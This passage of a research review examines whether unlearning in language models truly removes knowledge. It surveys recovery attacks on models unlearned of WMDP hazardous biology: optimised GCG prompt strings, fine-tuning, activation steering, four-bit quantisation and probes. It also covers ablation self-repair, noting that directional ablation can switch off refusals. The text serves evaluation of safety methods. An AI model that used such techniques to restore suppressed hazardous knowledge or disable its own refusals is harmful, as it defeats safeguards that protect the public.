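Optimised prompts seem to avoid the problem of teaching, because they leave the weights unchanged. Łucki and colleagues developed Enhanced GCG, which automatically searches for a string of text to put before a question so that an unlearned model will answer it. One such string, used for every question, raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

Feng and colleagues object that the string may be long enough to hold the answers. A choice among four options takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so they estimate that getting 55% of about 1,300 questions right requires

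$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

The string has 100 tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text, and each comes from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000. It can therefore hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

The true requirement is smaller than they estimate, since a model that guesses already gets a quarter of the answers right. The theoretical minimum for reaching accuracy $p$ on four equally likely options is

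$$2 - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2 3$$

bits per question, where $H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability $p$. At 55% this comes to about 0.29 bits, or some 380 bits for the whole test. The string could hold that four times over.

But the string's capacity doesn't show how much information the search put into it. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on only six questions, and the answers to six four-choice questions amount to 12 bits. The search also pulled the unlearned model's internal representations towards those of the original model, which did know the biology. Some information could have leaked that way, but only through the original model's activations on a handful of prompts. If the string injected the knowledge, it would have had to work as an answer key to more than 1,200 other questions, for a model that nobody had trained to read it. Feng and colleagues cite a theorem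 that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can approximate any function from one sequence to another. That theorem assumes that the weights can be chosen freely, whereas here they are fixed and only the prompt varies. So the bit count shows only that the string's length does not rule out injection.

Feng and colleagues also trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP biology test until it had overfitted, meaning it had largely memorised the questions. They used this copy and seven of the questions to optimise a string, then placed the string in front of the questions for the ordinary model, which had not undergone unlearning. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A prompt can therefore raise a model's score even when no knowledge has been suppressed, so a higher score after prompting is not enough to prove suppression.

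The experiment is weaker evidence that the string supplied the answers, because the ordinary model, which scored 39.9%, already had some knowledge of biology that the string may have helped it use. Testing the string on a model with no knowledge of biology would help separate the two explanations.

One measure that Feng and colleagues recommend does count what the prompt supplies. The adversarial compression ratio of a text $y$ is

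$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model $M$ produce $y$ and $|\cdot|$ is length in tokens. A ratio above 1 means that the model gave back more text than the investigator put in. For the biology answers, the median was 2.50 in the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. Both methods made the answers harder to extract, but at the median the prompt was still shorter than the answer. These ratios also need a comparison model, because the question itself makes some answers easy to predict.

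### How the question format changes the result

A researcher can score a multiple-choice question in more than one way. Let $p$ be the question followed by its lettered options, and $q$ the question alone. The researcher can take the letter the model finds most probable,

$$\arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Pr(\ell \mid p; M),$$

or the option whose full text is most probable after the question,

$$\arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a \mid q; M).$$

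Dividing by the length $|a|$ avoids penalising options for being long. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning tended to restore the original accuracy on WMDP biology when they scored letters but not when they scored text, particularly after NPO. The optimised string did even worse, giving 53.9% accuracy on letters but only 26.3% on answers the model wrote out itself.

The format of the fine-tuning data also affects recovery. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two models, one unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and the other with RMU on prose, on retain data in both formats. Recovery generally took fewer examples when the fine-tuning format matched the one used for unlearning. An investigator who doesn't know how a developer unlearned a model may therefore choose the less effective format and underestimate how much the model can recover.

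If a model picks the right letter on multiple-choice questions far more often than a suitable comparison model, its weights must hold information about the answers, even if it scores low on written answers. The gap between the two scores matters more for judging how dangerous the model is. Łucki and colleagues noticed that their strings easily got the RMU model to discuss WMDP questions again, but that its replies were often wrong and overconfident. Such a model is less useful to someone planning an attack than its multiple-choice score suggests.

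### Controls where the right result is known

The best way to find out whether a test detects knowledge is to run it on models whose knowledge the researcher controls. Deeb and Roger had two such models for their invented birthdays. The one that had never seen the birthdays reached only 31.2% after retraining, about 6 percentage points above the 25% expected from chance. Guessing alone could produce that score, because guessing on 157 four-choice questions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and their procedure keeps the best accuracy from six learning rates, each measured after every one of six passes through the data.

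The same retraining raised accuracy from 35% to 83% in the model that still held the birthdays in its frozen layers. Hiding the birthdays had been harder than recovering them. Deeb and Roger had to search extensively over training settings, and even with the best settings they needed several attempts before the unlearning worked.

These controls cover only the invented birthdays. Nobody has a copy of Llama 3 that learned everything except the dates of twentieth-century events, so for pretrained facts Deeb and Roger had to rely on removing related questions instead. A regularity like the one that helped Phi-1.5 could therefore have inflated some of those recovery rates. It seems unlikely to explain the recovery of historical years, because the options are four dates, such as 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, and the wording gives no clue to the answer. Exam questions leave more room for such clues,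 although Deeb and Roger kept each subject area entirely within either the retraining questions or the test questions.

### Same outputs, different weights

Testing on held-out facts doesn't work for a skill, because a skill has no list of independent answers to split into two groups. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) instead compares how quickly models relearn a skill, and it includes the oracle model that this comparison needs.

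In one experiment the skill was Korean. The reference model, with about 100 million weights, was trained on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean. The oracle model had the same design but was trained only on the English. In a second experiment, with models of about 300 million weights, the reference model learned all four operations of arithmetic, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

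They then trained the reference model to give the same outputs as the oracle. This is distillation, in which a student model learns to copy the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ is the oracle's probability for token $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the student's. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The training text included Korean, so the reference model had to become as bad at Korean as the oracle was. Lee and colleagues also distilled the oracle into a student that started from random weights. In both cases the loss fell towards zero.

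Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on the missing skill for 500 steps (about eight million tokens of Korean in the language experiment). They tried ten learning rates and compared each model's fastest relearning. The student that started as the reference model relearned quickly. The student that started from random weights was much slower, and its progress closely matched the oracle's. The same pattern appeared at every learning rate and in both experiments.

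All three models were fine-tuned on the same data, so the data can't explain why one relearned Korean faster. Their outputs were also nearly the same before fine-tuning, so the faster model did not start with visibly better Korean. Distillation can't explain the difference between the two students, because both had copied the same teacher on the same text. The students differed in their starting weights. One started from the weights of a model that had once learned Korean and the other did not, so the faster relearning must come from something that remained in those weights.

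The experiment doesn't show what that something was. The weights may have kept Korean vocabulary and grammar, or only internal features that make Korean easier to learn. In either case the skill comes back faster than it could be taught from scratch, which is enough to count as suppression. The models were tiny by current standards, and Korean made up half of the reference model's training, a far larger share than any hazardous subject would have. Lee and colleagues also matched outputs only on the kinds of text used in training, so the models may still have differed on other inputs.

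An unlearned model can also be harder to teach than an oracle that never knew the target. *UNO* (2025) applied the method to models that generate images, fine-tuning them briefly on 20 examples of a forgotten class. On a dataset of faces, every unlearned model produced more images of the forgotten class than an oracle retrained without it, as expected if the class had been suppressed. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer. Those models do not match the oracle either, presumably because something in their weights hinders learning the class. These figures come from single runs with 128 generated images per measurement.

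### When nothing comes back

Recovery is evidence of suppression if a model without the target knowledge does clearly worse after the same treatment. A failure to recover shows only that one attempt failed, so there is no equally simple control for it. Feng and colleagues similarly treat a positive result on memorisation measures such as the compression ratio as strong evidence that the information is present, and a negative result as inconclusive.

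A recovery attempt may fail because it used the wrong data. In Chen and colleagues' results for the 3B model, the RMU model scored 0.123 after fine-tuning on retain data alone, not far above the 0.071 of the model that had never seen the forget set. Fine-tuning on forget data alone gave a similarly small gap. An investigator who had tried only one of these would have thought the text almost entirely gone, yet fine-tuning on both raised the score to 0.755, while the never-taught model stayed at 0.082.

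Chen and colleagues explain why retain data may not be enough. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation that feeds into the weight and $\delta_i$ is the error signal at its output. If the fine-tuning text never activates $x_j$, the gradient is zero and the weight stays where unlearning left it. Changes to weights that matter only for the forgotten subject can therefore survive any amount of training on other subjects. This may be why *Beyond Forgetting* reports that unrelated samples fail to restore knowledge that a few related samples restore in full. The argument holds only approximately, since training also changes the activations as it goes along.

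*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which researchers edited a model's weights to suppress a secret it had memorised. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on background text never raised the secret's probability above 0.0026, which is below the ceiling of 0.016 for a model with random weights, but a single step of training on the secret itself brought it back. Because that training supplies the answer, the fast recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge remained without a comparison to a model that never knew the secret. Better evidence is that a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, detected the secret in the edited model with a perfect score throughout.

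A recovery attempt may also fail because it is too weak. When Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their NPO model on five examples from the forget set, its accuracy reached only 47.4%, and ten examples from the retain set raised it to only 52.7%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain examples restored all the lost accuracy. Deeb and Roger also needed a stronger attempt with a model that other researchers had trained specifically to resist fine-tuning. After they searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, its accuracy was as high as that of the original model after fine-tuning.

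Retraining on T can also miss facts that unlearning hid one by one. If one group of weights blocks Aidan Li's birthday and another blocks Alla Nelles's, retraining on Li's may leave Nelles's hidden. Deeb and Roger tested only a mild version of this with their hidden model, because they encouraged unlearning to treat individual people differently but couldn't ensure that it used different weights for each. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that its unlearned model initially answered none of 20 questions on one topic, and that giving an attacker part of the forget set recovered little beyond the facts supplied. This would happen whether unlearning had removed the remaining facts or hidden them one by one.

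Finally, a model may resist relearning because unlearning has damaged it too broadly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same fine-tuning attack on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned WMDP's biology and computer security. RMU models regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy. Versions in which unlearning had greatly changed how the model handled ordinary text regained little, because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Failure to recover is informative only if the model still works on other subjects. It is stronger evidence of removal if the investigator has also varied the data, the question format and the learning rate, and has shown that the same attack can expose knowledge hidden on purpose.

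## What remains inside a model that appears to have forgotten?

Fine-tuning an unlearned model changes the weights researchers want to examine, and it can teach the model some of what it seems to recover. Researchers can avoid both problems by reading the unlearned model's activations unchanged, or by changing the prompt, the activations or the precision of the weights without any training. Most of the 2026 studies that use these methods find that much of the seemingly lost knowledge remains, but some of their measures are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

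### Four outcomes of unlearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearned models by how much damage unlearning did to other abilities and by whether a short period of fine-tuning undoes the forgetting. Let $E(\theta, T)$ be the accuracy on a test $T$ of a model with weights $\theta$. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $\theta_u$ the weights after unlearning and $\theta_r$ the weights after relearning, the losses at the two stages are

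$$\Delta_u(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_u, T), \qquad \Delta_r(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_r, T).$$

Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the forget set and the retain set, and non-catastrophic if it is close to zero on the retain set. It is reversible if $\Delta_r$ on the forget set is close to zero, and irreversible if it stays large. This gives four regimes:

| | Relearning restores the forget set | Relearning does not restore it |
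|---|---|---|
| **Retain set collapses too** | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |
| **Retain set survives** | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic |

Developers want the result in the bottom right corner. Xu and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, and they limit relearning to no more text than the forget set contains. "Irreversible" therefore means only that this much fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge, which is a weaker claim than saying the knowledge was removed.

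Most of the experiments use Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, and a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model's accuracy is 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. After a single request to forget, gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set lowered forget accuracy to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. Relearning brought it back to about 77%. Models trained on random labels also ended at about 77%, but this is weak evidence of recovery because unlearning had lowered their accuracy by only 1 to 5 points.

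Xu and colleagues place single unlearning requests in the reversible, non-catastrophic regime and describe the damage to the retain set as a drop of 2% to 5%. But in their own results, plain gradient ascent lowered scores on the retain set by 11.5 to 16 points, not much less than the drop of 13.5 to 20.7 points on the forget set.

The other regimes appeared when the model processed 100 requests one after another. The table shows percentage accuracy after gradient ascent and then after relearning on the whole forget set. GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

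| Learning rate | Forget set | Retain set | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | 39.6 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 12.3 → 39.9 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 0.0 → 39.9 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Catastrophic forgetting is reversible at the first two learning rates and irreversible at the highest. The forget-set scores are the weakest evidence that knowledge survived, because the fine-tuning used the same text as the test. This overlap may also explain why the relearned models slightly outperform the original. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning sharpens the model's representations, but one more round of training on the test text would have a similar effect. The mathematics scores are harder to attribute to the fine-tuning, which used abstracts and code. At the middle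 learning rate, the model went from solving none of the problems to solving as many as it had before unlearning, so the ability must have survived the collapse.

The main experiments never produced irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, and as little as a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Xu and colleagues came closest with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Forget accuracy fell to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on retain data raised it only to 46.9%. In a second setting, it fell to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because neither recovery attempt used the forget set. The models also lost 9.6 and 14.1 points on the retain set, so the forgetting was not very selective.

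### Measuring how far the activations have moved

At any one layer, the activations for an input are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A set of inputs forms a cloud of points. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the next largest spread.

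Xu and colleagues use PCA in two ways. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the main direction before and after unlearning, so it is 1 if the direction has not turned and 0 if it has turned by a right angle. PCA shift records how far the centre of the cloud has moved. If the centre at layer $i$ moves by $a_i$ along the original model's first direction and by $b_i$ along its second, the average over all $L$ layers is the mean PCA distance:

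$$\text{PCA distance} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{a_i^2 + b_i^2}.$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores the position of the cloud and compares its internal arrangement. For each model, the researcher tabulates how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, after subtracting the averages. If $K_X$ is the table for the original model and $K_Y$ the table for the unlearned one,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(K_X^2)}\sqrt{\text{Tr}(K_Y^2)}},$$

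where $\text{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. The result is 1 if the two arrangements match and near 0 if they are unrelated. If unlearning rotated all the activations together, PCA similarity would fall while CKA stayed at 1, which is one reason to use both.

Fisher information concerns the weights. For each weight $w$, it is the average of

$$\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

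over a set of texts, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the text $y$ after $x$. A high value means that a small change in the weight would alter the predictions considerably. A general fall in these values means that the predictions have become less sensitive to the weights.

After a single unlearning request, Yi-6B's PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer, and its Fisher values shifted slightly, then returned with relearning. These measures are more useful when accuracy has collapsed. Gradient ascent reduced Llama 3 8B Instruct's forget accuracy to 0.0% at both a low and a high learning rate, but the mean PCA distance was 2.6 at the low rate and 33.9 at the high rate. Relearning raised forget accuracy to 77.2% in the low-rate model and to 0.2% in the high-rate model.

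The distance is less reliable for comparing unlearning methods. With NPO at the high learning rate, the same Llama model had a distance of only 1.3, half that of the model that recovered fully, yet relearning restored its accuracy to just 43.6%. The scale also differs between models, since Qwen3-14B recovered to 77.0% from a distance of 40.4. Xu and colleagues say that their measures predict recovery when the amount and source of relearning data are fixed, and the Llama results suggest that the unlearning method should be fixed as well.

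One explanation for the gap between scores and activations is that it depends on which layers' weights change. The last layers convert activations into next-token probabilities, and a small change there can make a correct answer very unlikely while leaving the earlier layers almost unchanged. A large change spread over many layers is harder to undo because each layer's altered output becomes the next layer's input.

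### Hidden answers

A theorem in Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, makes this possibility exact for the final layer. That layer takes the last activations $R$ and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, $V = WR + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are weights. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. It depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing:

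$$\frac{e^{V_i + \lambda}}{\sum_j e^{V_j + \lambda}} = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

Suppose that moving $R$ along some direction $v$ raises every token's score by the same amount. The model could then store an answer as a position along $v$, and no trace of the answer would reach its replies. Let $S$ be the sensitive answer, $Z$ the next token the model produces and $C$ the text so far. If the scores depart from a uniform shift by at most $\varepsilon$ per unit moved along $v$, the theorem gives

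$$I(S; Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for a given answer, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely that position varies between answers, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise around it. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output reveals nothing about $S$, but the activations can carry any amount of information about it. The result assumes normally distributed noise that is independent of the answer. It proves that information can be hidden in this way, but experiments are needed to show whether it is.

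Reisizadeh and colleagues used probes to look for hidden answers in the unlearned model. For each layer, they trained a copy of the output layer to read that layer's activations. They used 80% of the questions in the forget set for training and the other 20% for testing. These probes write out answers, whereas most earlier probes choose between options.

One question in a benchmark of news articles is which year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, and the correct answer is 2005. After unlearning with NPO, Llama 2 7B answered "2004", but a probe on layer 28 of 32 produced "2005". On this benchmark, three of the five unlearning methods, including NPO, brought word-for-word recall in the output close to zero, and the other two lowered its score from 56.3 to 22.5 and 13.9. Probes on several layers still reconstructed a good deal of the text. Results were similar on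 TOFU and on WMDP's biology questions, which were rewritten as open-ended questions.

RMU gave the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP biology, 31.2% against 42.5% for NPO, and simple probes that choose between options found little in its layers. But probes that write answers recovered more from RMU than from the other methods. RMU may therefore have disrupted what a model needs to pick a letter while leaving much of the biology available to a probe that can use whole sentences.

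A probe's correct answers may come partly from its own training. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors. If Reisizadeh and colleagues split the questions at random, the probe trained on other questions about nearly every author in its test. The same kind of overlap may have inflated the gains in Feng and colleagues' experiment with Phi-1.5. The missing control is a probe on a model that never saw the forget set. Comparing the probe's score with the model's own answers can't replace this control, because the probe's training on the forget set may cause the difference.

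Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present. That is good evidence against removal, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information in any of its own processing. In the stag-party example, layer 28 held enough information to produce "2005" but the model replied "2004", so whatever the probe found there did not determine the reply. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the replies change.

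### Scattered activations

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to detect knowledge without training a probe. They took a question about, say, Harry Potter, made a second version with the identifying names replaced, and subtracted the model's activations for the second from those for the first. This mostly cancels the effect of the shared wording and leaves the effect of the names. The differences for many questions should point in roughly the same direction if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

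To measure scatter, they divide the questions into ten groups and find the average direction $d_b$ of the differences in each group $b$. One of their scores is

$$1 - \text{mean}_{b\neq b'}\left(d_b\cdot d_{b'}\right)^2,$$

which is 0 when all the groups point along one line and 1 when they are at right angles to one another. Across ten models, the score was on average 0.69 higher for 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors than for 96 questions about Harry Potter, and it was higher for TOFU in every model.

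That gap probably overstates how well the score detects ignorance. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so 100 questions cover at least five unrelated people, while the Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world. Differences for several people would scatter more than differences for one world, even if the model knew all of them. Testing a model on the same TOFU questions before and after it learns about the authors would remove this confound.

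Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare). After gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B's answers had no overlap with the forgotten text, but its scatter was almost unchanged, a sign that the knowledge was still organised as before. They also compared scatter with how well several attacks recovered the knowledge, across about 45 unlearned models. Attacks that put examples in the prompt tended to recover less from models with more scatter (a rank correlation of −0.51), while attacks that altered the activations tended to recover more (+0.48, using a related measure of scatter).

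A scattered model may be safer against one attack and more exposed to another, so scatter can't be used to measure how much knowledge remains. A correlation of 0.5 also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. The correlation for prompts is even less useful in practice, because examples in the prompt produced almost no recovery in any of the models, which leaves little to predict. Compared with the measures of Xu and colleagues, scatter predicted recovery better for examples in the prompt, CKA did better for automatically optimised prompts, and the two were nearly level for altered activations.

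### Steering the model back

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) recovered unlearned facts in several languages by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it answers without changing its weights. They translated TOFU, a dataset about fictional authors, into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on it. They then trained the models to give replies such as "I don't know" to questions about two of the authors (1%). A second language model judged whether each answer matched the true one.

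Even before unlearning, the models held facts that they could not express in every language. Qwen learned about the authors in English and scored 93 on English questions but 11 on German ones. When the prompt asked it to answer the German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. It had evidently connected the German questions with the right facts but failed to put the answers into German. Unlearning in one language also affected another. A Qwen model taught in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English, yet unlearning the English versions of the questions lowered its Turkish score by 55 points.

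The activations of the unlearned model and the original taught model were very similar until the later layers, which suggests that unlearning mainly affected how the model turns facts into answers. But PCA showed the two models separating as early as layer 10 for Chinese questions. In all the languages, it also showed that unlearning had not returned the activations to where they were before the model learned about the authors. Xiang and colleagues also warn that similar activations don't guarantee that a model is retrieving the same facts.

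Their steering experiment tests this more directly. They took a different group of authors, made a copy of the taught model unlearn them, and recorded how the activations changed on English questions. This gave one direction $g$ for each layer, scaled to length 1. While the first unlearned model answered questions about the two forgotten authors, they altered its activations $h$ in three consecutive layers:

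$$h' = h - \alpha\,\|h\|\,g,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\|h\|$ is the length of $h$. On English questions the change recovered over half of the lost score in Qwen, and Gemma recovered about 90%. The English direction also helped in the other four languages, most of all in Chinese. Random directions of the same size gave much smaller and less consistent gains.

This is stronger evidence than a probe gives. The direction came from questions about other people, so it could not contain the forgotten facts, which must have come from the model's own weights. The model's own later layers also produced the answers, so the facts were stored in a form the model could use. Łucki and colleagues restored an RMU model's biology score by removing particular directions from the model, which suggests the same is true of knowledge from pretraining.

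Xiang and colleagues chose the strength and the number of layers using the forgotten questions, so the recovered scores are an upper bound. Computing the direction also requires the taught model from before unlearning. Anyone who had that model could ask it the questions directly, so the procedure can help diagnose suppression but makes little sense as an attack. The experiment covers two invented authors, taught by fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining may behave differently.

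### Compression

Compressing a model can also bring forgotten knowledge back. Developers often save memory by storing weights with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues reported in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that four-bit quantisation, which limits each weight to one of 16 values, restored knowledge in some unlearned models without any training or access to the forget set.

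Rounding can undo a small change. Suppose the permitted values are 0.05 apart and unlearning lowers a weight from 0.112 to 0.108. Both round to 0.10, so the compressed unlearned model has the same weight as the compressed original. Methods that protect the retain set are vulnerable to this because they tend to make small changes. The reversal is rarely exact, since a weight that began close to a boundary, such as 0.126, may cross it after a tiny change.

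Xu and colleagues tried the same thing on Yi-6B and recovered nothing. They started from a model that had gone through 100 requests of gradient ascent, with a forget accuracy of 0.00%. These are its scores after each attempt:

| Attempt | Forget accuracy (%) | Mean PCA distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 31.7 |
| Four-bit compression | 0.00 | 32.2 |
| Five forget-set examples in the prompt | 0.01 | 30.8 |
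| Paraphrased questions | 0.03 | 29.1 |
| A standard jailbreak prompt | 0.03 | 30.0 |
| Relearning | 78.21 | 1.0 |

They conclude that only relearning reliably restores forgotten knowledge, but the table covers only one method and one model in general collapse. The results most likely clash because of the size of the change. A hundred rounds of gradient ascent can push many weights past a rounding boundary, and compression then preserves the damage. Counting how many weights round to a new value in each kind of model would test this explanation, as would compressing Yi-6B after a single request, when its activations had barely moved.

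The prompts probably failed for a related reason. At similar learning rates, the same procedure left Yi-6B unable to solve school mathematics problems or to assign reasonable probabilities to ordinary text. A prompt can only draw on abilities the model still has, and this model had almost none until relearning restored them. By contrast, Łucki and colleagues used an optimised prompt to recover much of the biology score in an RMU model that still answered general-knowledge questions almost as well as it had before unlearning.

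However, general collapse can't explain every failure of prompting. Examples in the prompt also barely helped the models that Peleg and colleagues tested, and more than half of those models kept at least 80% of their original performance on the retain set. Ordinary examples may be too weak to overcome suppression even in a working model, whereas an optimised string or a well-chosen steering direction acts more strongly on the activations.

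An unlearned model can retain information even if compression does not bring it back. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested unlearning methods on the news benchmark, including SURE, which Zhiwei Zhang's group proposed in response to their finding about compression. Probes on the final layers of the SURE model recovered more of the forgotten facts than its output contained. Fine-tuning it for 75 steps on part of the forget set raised its score on the forgotten facts from 38.7 to 49.5, compared with 63.7 for the original model.

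## What happens after neurons or attention heads are ablated?

A language model can recover in two ways after researchers ablate part of it. In self-repair, later parts of the network compensate for the missing part while the model processes the same input. In relearning, researchers train the damaged model further and the lost ability returns. Self-repair involves no training, so whatever the model can still do must come from its remaining weights. Relearning, like fine-tuning after unlearning, raises the question of whether the training restored the ability or taught it again.

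### Direct and total effects

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block of thousands of neurons, which transforms that information. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the total to a standard size and converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

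Because the outputs are added together, the logit of the correct token splits into one contribution per component plus a constant $b$:

$$\text{logit} = b + \sum_i \text{DE}_i.$$

$\text{DE}_i$ is the direct effect of component $i$, calculated with the rescaling held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let the later layers respond. A component also passes information to later layers, so ablating it should do at least as much damage as losing its direct effect. Often it does less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap as

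$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Researchers have to put something in place of the ablated output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resample ablation uses its output on an unrelated text. Directional ablation removes a single direction from the activations instead of a whole component. For activations $h$ and a direction $r$ of length 1,

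$$h' = h - (r\cdot h)\,r,$$

so the part of $h$ that lies along $r$ becomes zero and the rest stays the same. Researchers have used this method to switch off refusals.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They used resample ablation and tracked the logit of the model's preferred answer. For most prompts and layers, ablation reduced this logit less than the layer's direct effect predicted. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed.

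Late feed-forward blocks also responded. They normally push down the logit of the leading answer, but they pushed it down less once the attention layer supporting that answer was ablated. When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Self-repair does not require dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network at each step. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair by training the rest of the network to work without those parts, but Chinchilla 7B self-repairs and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break components and have a similar effect.

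Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads rather than whole layers, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They used up to a million tokens of general text, which is more varied than factual prompts, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every family showed self-repair, but it was partial and noisy. The same head might be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on another. Sometimes the model predicted the correct token better without the head.

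### Two mechanisms and a worked example

In Pythia-1B, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer, which have no later heads or neurons to compensate for them. The remaining candidate was the final rescaling, known as LayerNorm. This step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ is the divisor before ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no other component responds,

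$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

The first term is positive when $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the logit is positive. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough estimate because they had to clip each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

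The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Some neurons subtract part of what an earlier head adds, so they subtract less when that head is ablated. A few neurons account for much of this effect, but which ones they are changes with the text. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. For one Pythia head, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

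A small example shows how these mechanisms can hide a head with a large direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which a head contributes 2. A later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 1.6. If researchers ablate the head, its 2 points disappear and so does the neuron's subtraction:

$$10 - 2 + 1.6 = 9.6.$$

If the smaller residual stream also raises $S/S'$ to 1.02, the logit becomes $9.6 \times 1.02 \approx 9.79$. Ablating a head with a direct effect of 2 has then lowered the logit by about 0.21, so self-repair is $-0.21 + 2 = 1.79$.

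In this example, the neuron had been cancelling most of the head's signal all along, so the head's net contribution was 0.4 and no other component took over its work. McGrath and colleagues separate cancellation from true replacement with a toy network whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component to be ablated. If $f$ always equals $-x$, the output is zero before and after ablation. If $f$ is zero while $x$ works and supplies the missing value when $x$ is ablated, the output keeps its original value. Ablating $x$ leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only the network with a replacement produces the answer.

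### Dormant backups or standing counterweights?

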